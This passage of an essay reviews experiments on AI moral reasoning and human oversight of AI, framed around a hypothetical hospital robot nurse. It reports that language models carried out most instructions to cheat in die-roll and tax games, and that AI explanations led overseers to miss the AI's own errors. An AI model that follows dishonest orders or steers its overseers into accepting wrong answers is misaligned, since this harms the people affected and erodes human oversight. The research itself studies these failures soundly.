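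A good answer to a moral question does not guarantee a good action. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* cites several studies that found a gap between models' stated values and the values reflected in their actions. A robot that can write an excellent essay on respecting patients' refusals might still wake a patient who had asked to sleep if its task is to deliver twelve doses by midnight.

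### Which steps machines do well

The results can be matched to the steps of a moral decision.

| Step | How current models do |
|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | Well when a written case states it clearly, worse with irrelevant details, and much worse with video in 2025 |
| Predicting outcomes | Mostly untested here, with some simple causes missed |
| Applying rules | Fairly well when told which theory to use, especially utilitarian and deontological ones |
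| Weighing conflicting claims | The lowest average in *MoReBench*, and unstable when models answer without reasoning |
| Choosing | Often affected by wording, though less so in some models that reason first |
| Acting | Not tested by written dilemmas |
| Answering for the choice | Persuasive explanations that may not be the real reasons, and no ability to take responsibility |

Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. That seems plausible for listing and explaining the considerations in a written case. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* partly supports it, since GPT-5 outscored people on every measure, including practical wisdom, where people did worst. But tests of how well models weigh claims mostly lack a human comparison. They show that models are worse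 at weighing claims than at listing them, but not that a tired doctor would weigh them better.

This pattern suggests that a robot is better suited to advising than to deciding. Before the doctor decides about the morphine, the robot could suggest options besides giving or withholding the full dose and list the considerations for her to weigh, including some she might have missed.

The hospital could also use the models' inconsistency to decide when to involve the doctor. The software could judge each request several times, with the options reversed and the question rephrased, and call her whenever the answers differ. This would catch some of the verdicts that depended on wording, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes however the question is phrased.

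## Experiments on whether people catch machine errors

The hospital would still rely on the doctor to notice mistakes that rephrasing doesn't expose, and many experiments have tested how well people catch machine errors. Researchers typically have people do a task alone, run a machine on the same task, and then let people see the machine's answers before they decide.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than whichever was better alone.

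The experiments used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each of 370 results into a number called Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score together − average score of the better partner alone) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary from person to person. The average g was −0.23, so if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the team scores 2.3 points below its better member. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is small but probably real, and the people usually didn't improve on the machines. The machines usually helped the people, since teams beat humans working alone with a g of 0.64, though there were signs that journals had favoured experiments with this result.

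The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone, with g at 0.46 when the human was better and −0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which had the same setup and the same AI accuracy in both.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
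| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone gets 73 right, and people who see its answers get 69 right. Each review is either fake or genuine, so a person who overrules the AI either corrects a mistake or introduces one. People must have introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. For example, they might have corrected 8 of the AI's 27 mistakes and changed 12 of its right answers to wrong ones. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes.

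Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a genuine one has little basis for judging the AI's verdict. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the tension between Malle's two claims, since adding a human tended to lower accuracy where the machine was better than the human.

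However, average accuracy doesn't account for how serious each error is. A doctor who wrongly blocks ten doses and stops one fatal one makes the robot less accurate, but she may do more good than harm. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital.

### Why combining answers gains so little

The human and the machine can also answer separately, with a rule for choosing between their answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9 percent right, and the majority vote of a few people got 49.9 percent.

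People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, which limits what any rule could gain. When both are right or both are wrong, it doesn't matter whose answer the rule picks. When only the AI is right, picking the human's answer loses a point. A rule can therefore beat the AI only by picking the human's answer on that 8.9 percent, and a perfect rule would score about

68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8 percent

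Xu and colleagues tried rules that mostly relied on the human when the AI's confidence was low. The best rule scored 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from chance in that study.

The gain was small partly because the AI's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. On the questions about deception, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The questions the AI was unsure about were also hard for people. On a sample of them, people got 28.4 percent right and the AI got 37.7 percent.

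Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success at Google DeepMind with a single task, checking whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and they used the share of judgments that agreed as its confidence. It was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, the humans were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI only 60.5 percent. Leaving those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent:

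Gain = (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

The researchers picked the 62 percent cut-off because it worked best on these same sentences, so the method probably looks slightly better than it is. But a range of other cut-offs also did better than the AI alone.

Routing worked here because the AI's confidence was lower on sentences it was likely to get wrong, and people's accuracy fell less on those sentences than the AI's did. A hospital should check that both are true of its own robot and doctors before it lets the robot decide when to call the doctor.

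### More right answers but fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Many were like those an AI overseer might face, such as whether a model was lying or whether a robot's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

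There was more room for improvement than in Xu and colleagues' study. The groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0 percent. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human or AI answers, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better source.

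They also gave people help from an AI. In one method, Gemini broke each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Human accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent. But on the questions Gemini got wrong when working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent.

Converting their percentages into approximate numbers of right answers per 1,000 questions shows how both results can be true.

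| | Gemini right (634 questions) | Gemini wrong (366 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| People with help | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With Gemini's help, people gained 72 right answers on questions Gemini got right and lost 52 on questions it got wrong, for a net gain of 20. This help is useful if a hospital wants its doctors to answer more questions correctly. But if the hospital already has Gemini's answers and wants a doctor to correct them, the 72 extra right answers add nothing, because Gemini had already got those questions right, and the only effect of the help is that the doctor makes 52 fewer corrections.

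The other method gave people Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 61.7 percent, and accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so perhaps its reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing.

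When robot plans were detailed, help from an AI model also made people worse at recognising the dangerous ones. They recognised 89.7 percent without help, 84.9 percent with help from Gemini and 81.2 percent with help from Sonnet.

Shi and colleagues ran the helped and unhelped conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people, so they may have made different mistakes when helping. Still, Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. When they showed people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could have been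 due to chance.

### Automation bias, its opposite, and rare errors

The lost corrections look like automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described two forms of it in 1999, after an experiment in which people did simulated flight tasks with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Some participants made errors of omission, missing events because the aid didn't flag them. Some made errors of commission, following the aid's advice even though other instruments showed that it was wrong. A doctor would make an error of omission if she overlooked a patient's slow breathing because the robot hadn't raised an alarm, and an error of commission if she approved a dose that was clearly too high given the patient's chart.

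Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human. The people who changed the AI's right answers about hotel reviews to wrong ones also rejected good advice, though algorithm aversion may not have been the reason.

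Training against one of these tendencies may encourage the other. A hospital that keeps warning doctors about automation bias may end up with doctors who block good doses. To tell which problem a doctor has, the hospital would need to count separately the bad doses the doctor stops and the good doses the doctor blocks. The formula for when checking is worthwhile uses the same two counts.

Even a doctor who trusts the robot the right amount can stop looking carefully when errors are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for tools in images similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

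The newer experiments don't test whether people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because the AI in them made so many mistakes. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was wrong about one time in eight, and Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model got less than 70 percent right. A robot nurse that was safe enough to use might propose a bad dose once in several hundred requests. The worked example for the off-switch game assumed that a doctor would stop 60 percent of bad doses however rare they were. If people do miss a larger share of rarer errors, a better robot would make her checking less effective as well as less necessary. Doctors may do better than the participants, who were recruited online, because doctors have more training and more reason to care. But doctors also have to stay alert for months rather than an hour.

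### What might help

Many developers try to improve checking by having the machine provide explanations or confidence levels. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. Jain and colleagues tested this more closely, giving raters nine kinds of help with the sentences on which their fact-checker had low confidence.

Showing raters search results and relevant quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. Where the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without help. Where the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than those without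 help. A quotation can be accurate even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. For the robot nurse, this suggests showing the doctor the patient's breathing and recent doses before, or instead of, a recommended dose.

Leaving the uncertain sentences to raters who saw evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. But those raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, and practice seems to explain some of the gain. In a later round, people were much better at the task, and combining the AI with unaided raters reached 90.3 percent. By then, seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A display that helps doctors in their first month with the robot could therefore hinder them a year later.

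Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer, for example by asking them to decide first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, and a busy doctor would probably look for a way around them.

Several people also check more accurately than one. Jain and colleagues' raters were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. The gain depends on people making different mistakes, so a second doctor adds less if both have already read the same recommendation.

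Dividing a task between the human and the AI in advance would avoid having both make the same decision. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided tasks this way, and the average result was positive but too uncertain to show a benefit.

When errors are rare, a hospital could borrow a method from airports, which insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check. Fake requests for dangerous doses would give the doctor more errors to find and let the hospital measure how many she catches. They would also take up her time, and the hospital would have to make sure no robot delivered a dose from a fake request.

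Boredom may need a different remedy. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of students' tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade too generously. They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, and contact with other people doing the same job.

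Faas and colleagues used these wishes, along with psychological research on what makes work satisfying, to develop advice for designing oversight software. Their advice is sensible and resembles what Fitts and colleagues recommended for air traffic controllers. But a doctor who enjoys checking could still miss a wrong dose, and the workshops are evidence only about what makes checking bearable.

Some remedies are meant to improve the overseer's moral judgment. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, argue that oversight takes practical wisdom as well as procedures, and that people can develop this wisdom through regular practice. They based their exercises partly on how early monastic communities made decisions together.

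In their exercises, participants read about an AI system and write down what could go wrong and what should be done about it. Each person then reads a recommendation aloud without explaining it, while the others take notes. Everyone picks one recommendation from somebody else. In the longest version, small groups then combine and rank the recommendations.

Crafa and Scantamburlo tried this exercise in 2024 with 13 employees of an Italian company, 20 people at a research workshop and 15 students. The employees discussed an assistant their company was building to answer questions about internal documents. They pointed out that it might draw on outdated files and that colleagues might talk to each other less. The employees rated the exercise highly, and the company used their recommendations in developing the assistant. The researchers at the workshop tended to use stock phrases such as "human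 in the loop", perhaps because the system they discussed was fictional.

The evidence consists of worksheets, questionnaires and the organisers' observations, with no comparison group or count of errors caught, so it is unclear whether the exercises make anyone a better overseer. The exercises seem most promising for helping people notice what matters before a system is in use. They might lead a hospital committee to consider frightened patients when planning a robot, but they wouldn't keep a doctor alert while overseeing it at night.

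### Moral tasks and missing answer keys

Very few of these tasks involved a moral decision. Jain and colleagues tested only fact-checking. Xu and colleagues used 1,886 questions, of which 306 were about detecting deception and most of the rest tested knowledge, reading or reasoning. Vaccaro and colleagues classified tasks in several ways, but not by whether they involved a moral decision.

Shi and colleagues came closer, with 640 questions about whether a robot's plan was safe and 120 about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. The fairness questions are the most clearly moral ones, and they make up about 3 percent of the total. Both kinds of AI help raised people's accuracy on them by more than 30 points, which is encouraging for the idea that machines can advise people on moral questions. But the researchers took the right answers from legislation and medical sources,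 so a model could do well by knowing the law.

The shortage exists because researchers can't count errors without knowing the right answers. Shi and colleagues accepted only sets of questions whose answers were at least 90 percent reliable, which rules out most questions on which thoughtful people disagree.

When a moral question has no agreed right answer, it is hard to say what counts as catching an error. If a doctor overrules a robot because she gives more weight to pain relief, researchers can't say whether she corrected a mistake or made one without taking a side. If seeing the robot's advice makes doctors agree with it more often, the cause may be automation bias, or they may have been persuaded by a good argument.

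Jain and colleagues suggest that humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is plausible for what a particular person wants, but in the morphine case the preference is the patient's, and the doctor could misjudge it just as the robot could. A preference also doesn't settle what is right when it affects other people.

The hospital's simulated requests could still test the parts of the doctor's job that have right answers, such as noticing that the robot has overlooked a patient's refusal, confused two patients or misplaced a decimal point. Hardly anyone would dispute that these are mistakes, and their effects make them moral failures too.

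For the disputed cases, the hospital could measure how much the robot's advice influences doctors' decisions. Doctors would all judge the same simulated cases, but a randomly chosen half would see a recommendation to give the dose and the rest a recommendation to withhold it. If 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second gave the dose, switching the recommendation would have changed the share of doctors giving it by 50 percentage points. The hospital would still have to decide how much influence is too much, since a doctor who finds a case evenly balanced might reasonably follow the robot's advice.

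## Experiments on how machines change human moral choices

A doctor's approval is a weaker check if the robot's recommendation has already shaped her judgment. If switching the recommendation changes the share of doctors giving the dose by 50 percentage points, as in the hospital's imagined test, then at least half the doctors follow the robot whatever it recommends, and their approval provides no check.

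Machines can also affect a moral choice without changing anyone's opinion about it. The doctor might feel less responsible for the patient because a robot was involved, and so take less care. Or someone might deliberately have the robot do something they would be ashamed to do themselves, or blame it afterwards. These problems need different remedies. If the doctor decides before she sees the recommendation, it can't influence her judgment, but that wouldn't stop an administrator who wants to blame the robot.

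### Advice that changes the verdict

For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked two weeks after OpenAI released it and worded the question in several ways. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others argued against it. They kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 Americans, each of whom read one answer and then judged either the lever or the footbridge version of the trolley problem. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others read that it came from a moral adviser.

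In both versions, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice for it than after reading advice against it. In the footbridge version, the advice changed the majority's verdict. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made no significant difference.

Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. 80 percent thought they would, and 67 percent thought the other participants would have. But the verdicts participants believed they would have given alone still depended on which advice they had read, so they hadn't discounted it accurately. In three of four comparisons, the effect was no weaker than on their actual verdicts. Asking doctors whether they judge independently therefore can't tell a hospital whether they do.

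The researchers analysed only the 767 participants who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this in advance, but people who read advice closely may also be more open to it, so the effect on everyone could be smaller. The participants also had about five minutes and nothing at stake, unlike a doctor, who has to face the patient after deciding.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies, with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's. The advice didn't affect every decision, and it had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions. People who are especially afraid of being wrong were more easily swayed by both kinds of adviser, regardless of how much they trusted AI. A hospital concerned about AI's influence on its doctors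 might therefore miss some of those at risk if it looks only at the ones who are enthusiastic about new technology.

Changing one's mind because of a good argument is reasonable, but Krügel and colleagues describe ChatGPT's arguments as well phrased and not particularly deep. The side it took also varied with the wording of the question, so participants' moral views depended partly on how someone else had worded a question to a chatbot. Advice may influence people even without arguments. In earlier experiments that Krügel and colleagues summarise, people readily followed bare recommendations from machines despite clear warnings that the advice was unreliable.

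Newer models may be more consistent, but consistent advice can move many people in the same direction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises the possibility of a feedback loop in which models learn moral views from what people write online and then reinforce those views through their advice. Nobody has shown that this happens. If it does, people's judgment would gradually become less independent of the machines they are supposed to check, even among those who have never asked a machine for advice.

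### Three months with a robot adviser

In most of these experiments, participants just read a few paragraphs of text, while a doctor might work with the same robot for years. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested a longer relationship. For three months, 62 American military cadets did command exercises with an adviser that gathered intelligence and helped them check targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot with a humanlike face and 21 to a human.

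At the end, each cadet chose among five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill about 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill about 4 million. Cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after reading their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

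| | Human adviser (21 cadets) | Robot adviser (41 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the advice to minimise total deaths | 10 (48%) | 20 (49%) |
| Changed it again after the opposite advice | 10 of those 10 | 18 of those 20 |

Overall, 48 percent of the cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, nearly always towards it. After the second, 93 percent of those cadets changed their answer again, and every change at that stage was towards protecting civilians.

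Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after going along with advice. Some of the evidence fits, since 16 of the 30 cadets who changed their answer at first ended up returning to it. But the results could also mean that many cadets followed whatever advice they had read last. By the end, 19 cadets wanted to protect civilians more than they had at the start, in line with the latest advice, and only one wanted to protect them less.

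Giving half the cadets the two recommendations in the opposite order would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment also lacked a group that received no advice. Some people change their answer simply because a researcher asks again, which they may take as a hint that the first answer was wrong. The 48 percent figure therefore probably overstates how many cadets changed their answer because of the advice.

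The similar results for the robot and the human are only weak evidence that the two were equally persuasive. The groups were so small that either adviser could actually have been about 25 percentage points more persuasive than the other. Tossell and colleagues planned a test of whether the two were equally influential, but they don't report its result. Both advisers also gave their recommendations in writing, so the robot's face and voice may have mattered little when the cadets made their choices. One cadet with a human adviser couldn't remember who the adviser was.

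In their explanations, several cadets advised by the robot doubted that it understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet about half of the cadets in the robot group changed their answers after its advice. Few cadets in either group wrote that they were just following the adviser. They mostly gave moral reasons, which changed along with the advice. In the robot group, 20 cadets mentioned reducing total deaths after the first recommendation and 9 did after the second, while mentions of protecting civilians rose from 14 to 24.

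A doctor who agrees with the robot might likewise give a good reason without having reached her view independently. If the hospital requires written reasons for each approval, it will learn which considerations she accepted, but some of them may have come from the robot. If she also wrote down a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, the hospital could see how often she changes her mind.

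### An AI member of the group

An AI system might join a group discussion instead of advising one person, since hospitals often send hard cases to an ethics committee. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2026), Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues had 217 students discuss whether a self-driving car should swerve and sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course, or choose at random. They talked online for ten minutes in groups of three. In some groups, one of the three was secretly GPT-5, instructed either to be supportive or to question what the others wrote. Most participants didn't realise it was a machine.

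The supportive AI seemed to improve the discussion. People in its groups gave reasons or qualifications for 86 percent of their claims on average, compared with 76 percent in all-human groups. The questioning AI had no such effect in its groups, where the average was 77 percent. Groups with either kind of AI moved less between moral themes, which could mean they were more focused or that they settled too early on what mattered.

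About a fifth of participants changed their verdict after the discussion. The estimated chance of changing was 17 percent in the all-human groups, 21 percent with the supportive AI and 30 percent with the questioning AI, but the differences were not statistically significant. The estimate for the questioning AI is very uncertain, ranging from 15 to 51 percent, so this AI could have had a large effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

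This result is compatible with the much larger effect that Krügel and colleagues found. Jin and colleagues varied the AI's style and counted changes of verdict in any direction, so they weren't measuring whether people moved towards a recommendation. The AI also spoke to two people at once, who could support each other against it. An AI system that asks a committee for its reasons may therefore threaten the members' independence less than one that tells them what to do. But participants thought they were talking to another student, and they might have argued differently if they had known it was a machine.

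### Working close to a robot

Even a robot that gives no advice might change how people near it make moral choices. Eich and colleagues tested this by asking 222 people, most of them probably students, to imagine working with an industrial robot at each of the four levels of closeness on their scale. At each level, participants answered one dilemma about death and one about injury. In one, a faulty robot is heading for five coworkers at a deadly speed, and the participant can save them only by pushing a larger coworker into its path.

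People generally made more utilitarian choices in the scenarios where they worked more closely with the robot, and the effect was large. Eich and colleagues suggest that people may adapt to the robot's way of reasoning or shift responsibility onto it, but they did not measure either.

The design does not rule out simpler explanations. Every participant saw the scenarios in the same order, from the most distant robot to the closest. They had answered six similar questions before reaching the closest robot, and may have become more willing to sacrifice someone along the way. The study also used only one dilemma for each combination of closeness and type of harm, so a peculiarity of one story could be mistaken for an effect of closeness.

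One result suggests that the stories did matter. At the second-closest level, where the robot and the worker handed parts to each other, answers to the life-or-death dilemma shifted back towards refusing to sacrifice anyone, which closeness alone wouldn't predict. Eich and colleagues point out that the robot in that story just moved erratically, while in some of the others its failure arose from the work. A hospital has little reason to think that standing next to a robot makes a nurse more utilitarian until someone repeats the experiment with several dilemmas per level in random order.

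### Feeling less responsible

People can make a decision themselves and still not feel fully responsible for the outcome. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied this feeling in 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights. When a problem such as bad weather arose, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI had blocked two, four or five of the actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. After the last flight, which ended in a crash, participants rated how responsible they felt.

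Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause it and knew less about why it happened. Participants with six options didn't feel significantly more responsible than those with two.

Participants with one action also chose correctly more often and faster, but the experiment's design more or less guaranteed this. In the first nine flights, the simulated AI never blocked the right action, so the only available button was always the right one. Among the other participants, those with two options weren't significantly more accurate than those with six. The experiment therefore shows that a machine that makes no mistakes does well when people can't overrule it, but not that restricting people's choices makes them better overseers.

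The group with one action had roughly the same job as a doctor with an approval button. They could accept or refuse the machine's choice, and they refused only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Across all four groups, participants rejected every action 50 times according to the paper's results, or 44 times according to its discussion. Refusing was rarely attractive, because doing nothing wouldn't save the drone. A doctor who refuses a dose may be making a sensible choice, so she might feel more responsible than these participants did.

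The results are more troubling because of the last flight, in which Faas and colleagues made every available action fail so that all participants would experience a crash. People with several options felt more responsible than people with one, even though none of their options could have worked. They had made real choices on earlier flights, so they may have assumed that they had just made a bad one. People can therefore feel responsible because they seem to have had a choice, even if they didn't.

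A manufacturer could exploit this by adding a second button that does nothing useful, and the doctor would then feel responsible for harms she couldn't prevent. Faas and colleagues recognise that designers may be tempted to offer such choices, and cite Sterz and colleagues' argument that they don't make oversight effective. A doctor who blames herself for these harms may be easy to turn into the kind of scapegoat that Elish described.

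It isn't clear whether participants who took less responsibility for the crash assigned more of it to others. The paper's abstract states that judgments of the AI's responsibility didn't change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Judgments of the developer's responsibility didn't differ. Participants also rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", which some may have taken to be about causing the crash rather than moral responsibility.

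The practical worry is that people who feel less responsible will take less care. Faas and colleagues didn't test this, though participants' written explanations suggest that they stayed engaged throughout. To test it, researchers would need a machine that sometimes blocks the right action, so they could see whether people who feel less responsible are slower to notice when it does.

### Escaping blame

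A machine is useful as cover only if it reduces the blame its user receives. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether it does so in an experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose either to let their own answers determine another person's payment or to delegate to an agent. The agent was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The researchers made the algorithm exactly as accurate as the people in the room.

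The person whose payment was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (4 euros). The table shows the average change when the chosen answer was wrong and that person got nothing from it.

| Available agent | Decision-maker used her own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| An algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

Decision-makers who had delegated to the algorithm received 4.43 units (about 44 cents) more than those who had relied on themselves. Those who had delegated to a person received 0.97 units more, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. When the answer was right, delegating to either the algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

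Feier and colleagues conclude that people may be able to avoid punishment by delegating to machines, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The averages are all positive, so people mostly gave smaller rewards for failure rather than punishing it. The result for the algorithm barely reached statistical significance, and they didn't directly test whether 4.43 differs from 0.97. The study justifies a larger experiment, but it isn't enough for a hospital to assume that families will be gentler when a robot makes the mistake.

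Participants also didn't take advantage of any leniency. They delegated to the algorithm 56 percent of the time and to a person 46 percent, and this difference wasn't significant either. They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which helped the other person because the agent was then likely to do better. This seems more like a sensible division of work than an attempt to use a machine to avoid blame. Participants might behave differently once they had learned from experience that delegating was safer for them.

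*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) also found little sign that delegation itself made people behave worse. Participants often let a language model make decisions that affected a partner. They were about as generous to partners who had chosen to delegate as to partners whose decisions had been randomly assigned to the model. Average payoffs stayed about the same when participants couldn't tell whether a person or a model was deciding.

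### Getting a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence that people use machines to do what they wouldn't do themselves. In one experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had to have a simple program report for them, and the way they instructed it varied. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same results.

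| How the numbers were reported | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | About 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| The participant chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vaguer ways of instructing a program make cheating easier because people can avoid admitting to themselves what they are asking for. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how to increase it. This explanation fits the results well, but it is inferred from behaviour. They also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

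The 15 percent figure probably makes the dial look worse than it was, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. A participant who moved the dial one notch towards profit was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

The machine alone did not cause the cheating. When people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die-roll game they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. In a later tax game, they asked machines to declare 83 percent of the income and people to declare 85 percent, a small but significant difference.

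For a hospital, the result with the dial is the most worrying. An administrator who sets the robot nurse to "balance comfort against cost" never has to write that some patients will go without morphine. If she had to state which patients would wait and for how long, she would find it harder to ignore what she was choosing, and other people could object. This is a good reason to prefer the explicit instructions that Baum and colleagues recommend, though some people in the experiment wrote dishonest rules too.

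Delegation can also improve behaviour, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports for a game in which everyone risks losing money unless the group contributes enough. The same paper cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human. These findings may be compatible, because a selfish instruction in the group game could also hurt the person who gives it, while lying about a die roll only earns the liar money.

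### Machines that follow bad orders

Köbis and colleagues also gave the dishonest instructions to human agents and to four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). Human agents fully carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die-roll game and about 60 percent in the tax game, where the unpaid tax would have gone to the Red Cross.

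The people who refused acted as a check on the person giving the orders. A nurse who can object to a doctor's instruction provides the same check, and a hospital may lose it without noticing when a robot takes over the nurse's job. Having a doctor approve the robot's proposals doesn't replace that check, because the bad instruction may have come from the doctor or from the managers who configured the robot.

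General warnings helped only a little. When reminded that dishonesty violates fairness, three of the four models still cheated most of the time in the die-roll game. The most effective method was to end each user's instructions with a sentence that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls. To protect patients this way, a hospital would have to foresee each kind of bad order and forbid it specifically. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the hospital would need to test its own robot with orders that a decent nurse would refuse.

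## Caseworkers, judges and insurance doctors who check algorithms

Child-welfare workers, judges and insurance doctors already do the job the hospital has in mind for its doctor. They receive a machine's recommendation about someone's life and can reject it. Unlike decisions in most experiments, theirs can leave a child in danger, keep someone in jail or leave a patient with a large bill.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

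Call screeners at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families an investigator should visit. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20. It uses county records to estimate how likely each child in the family is to enter foster care or become the subject of another report, and screeners see the highest score. If a child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but screeners can still reject the report with a supervisor's approval.

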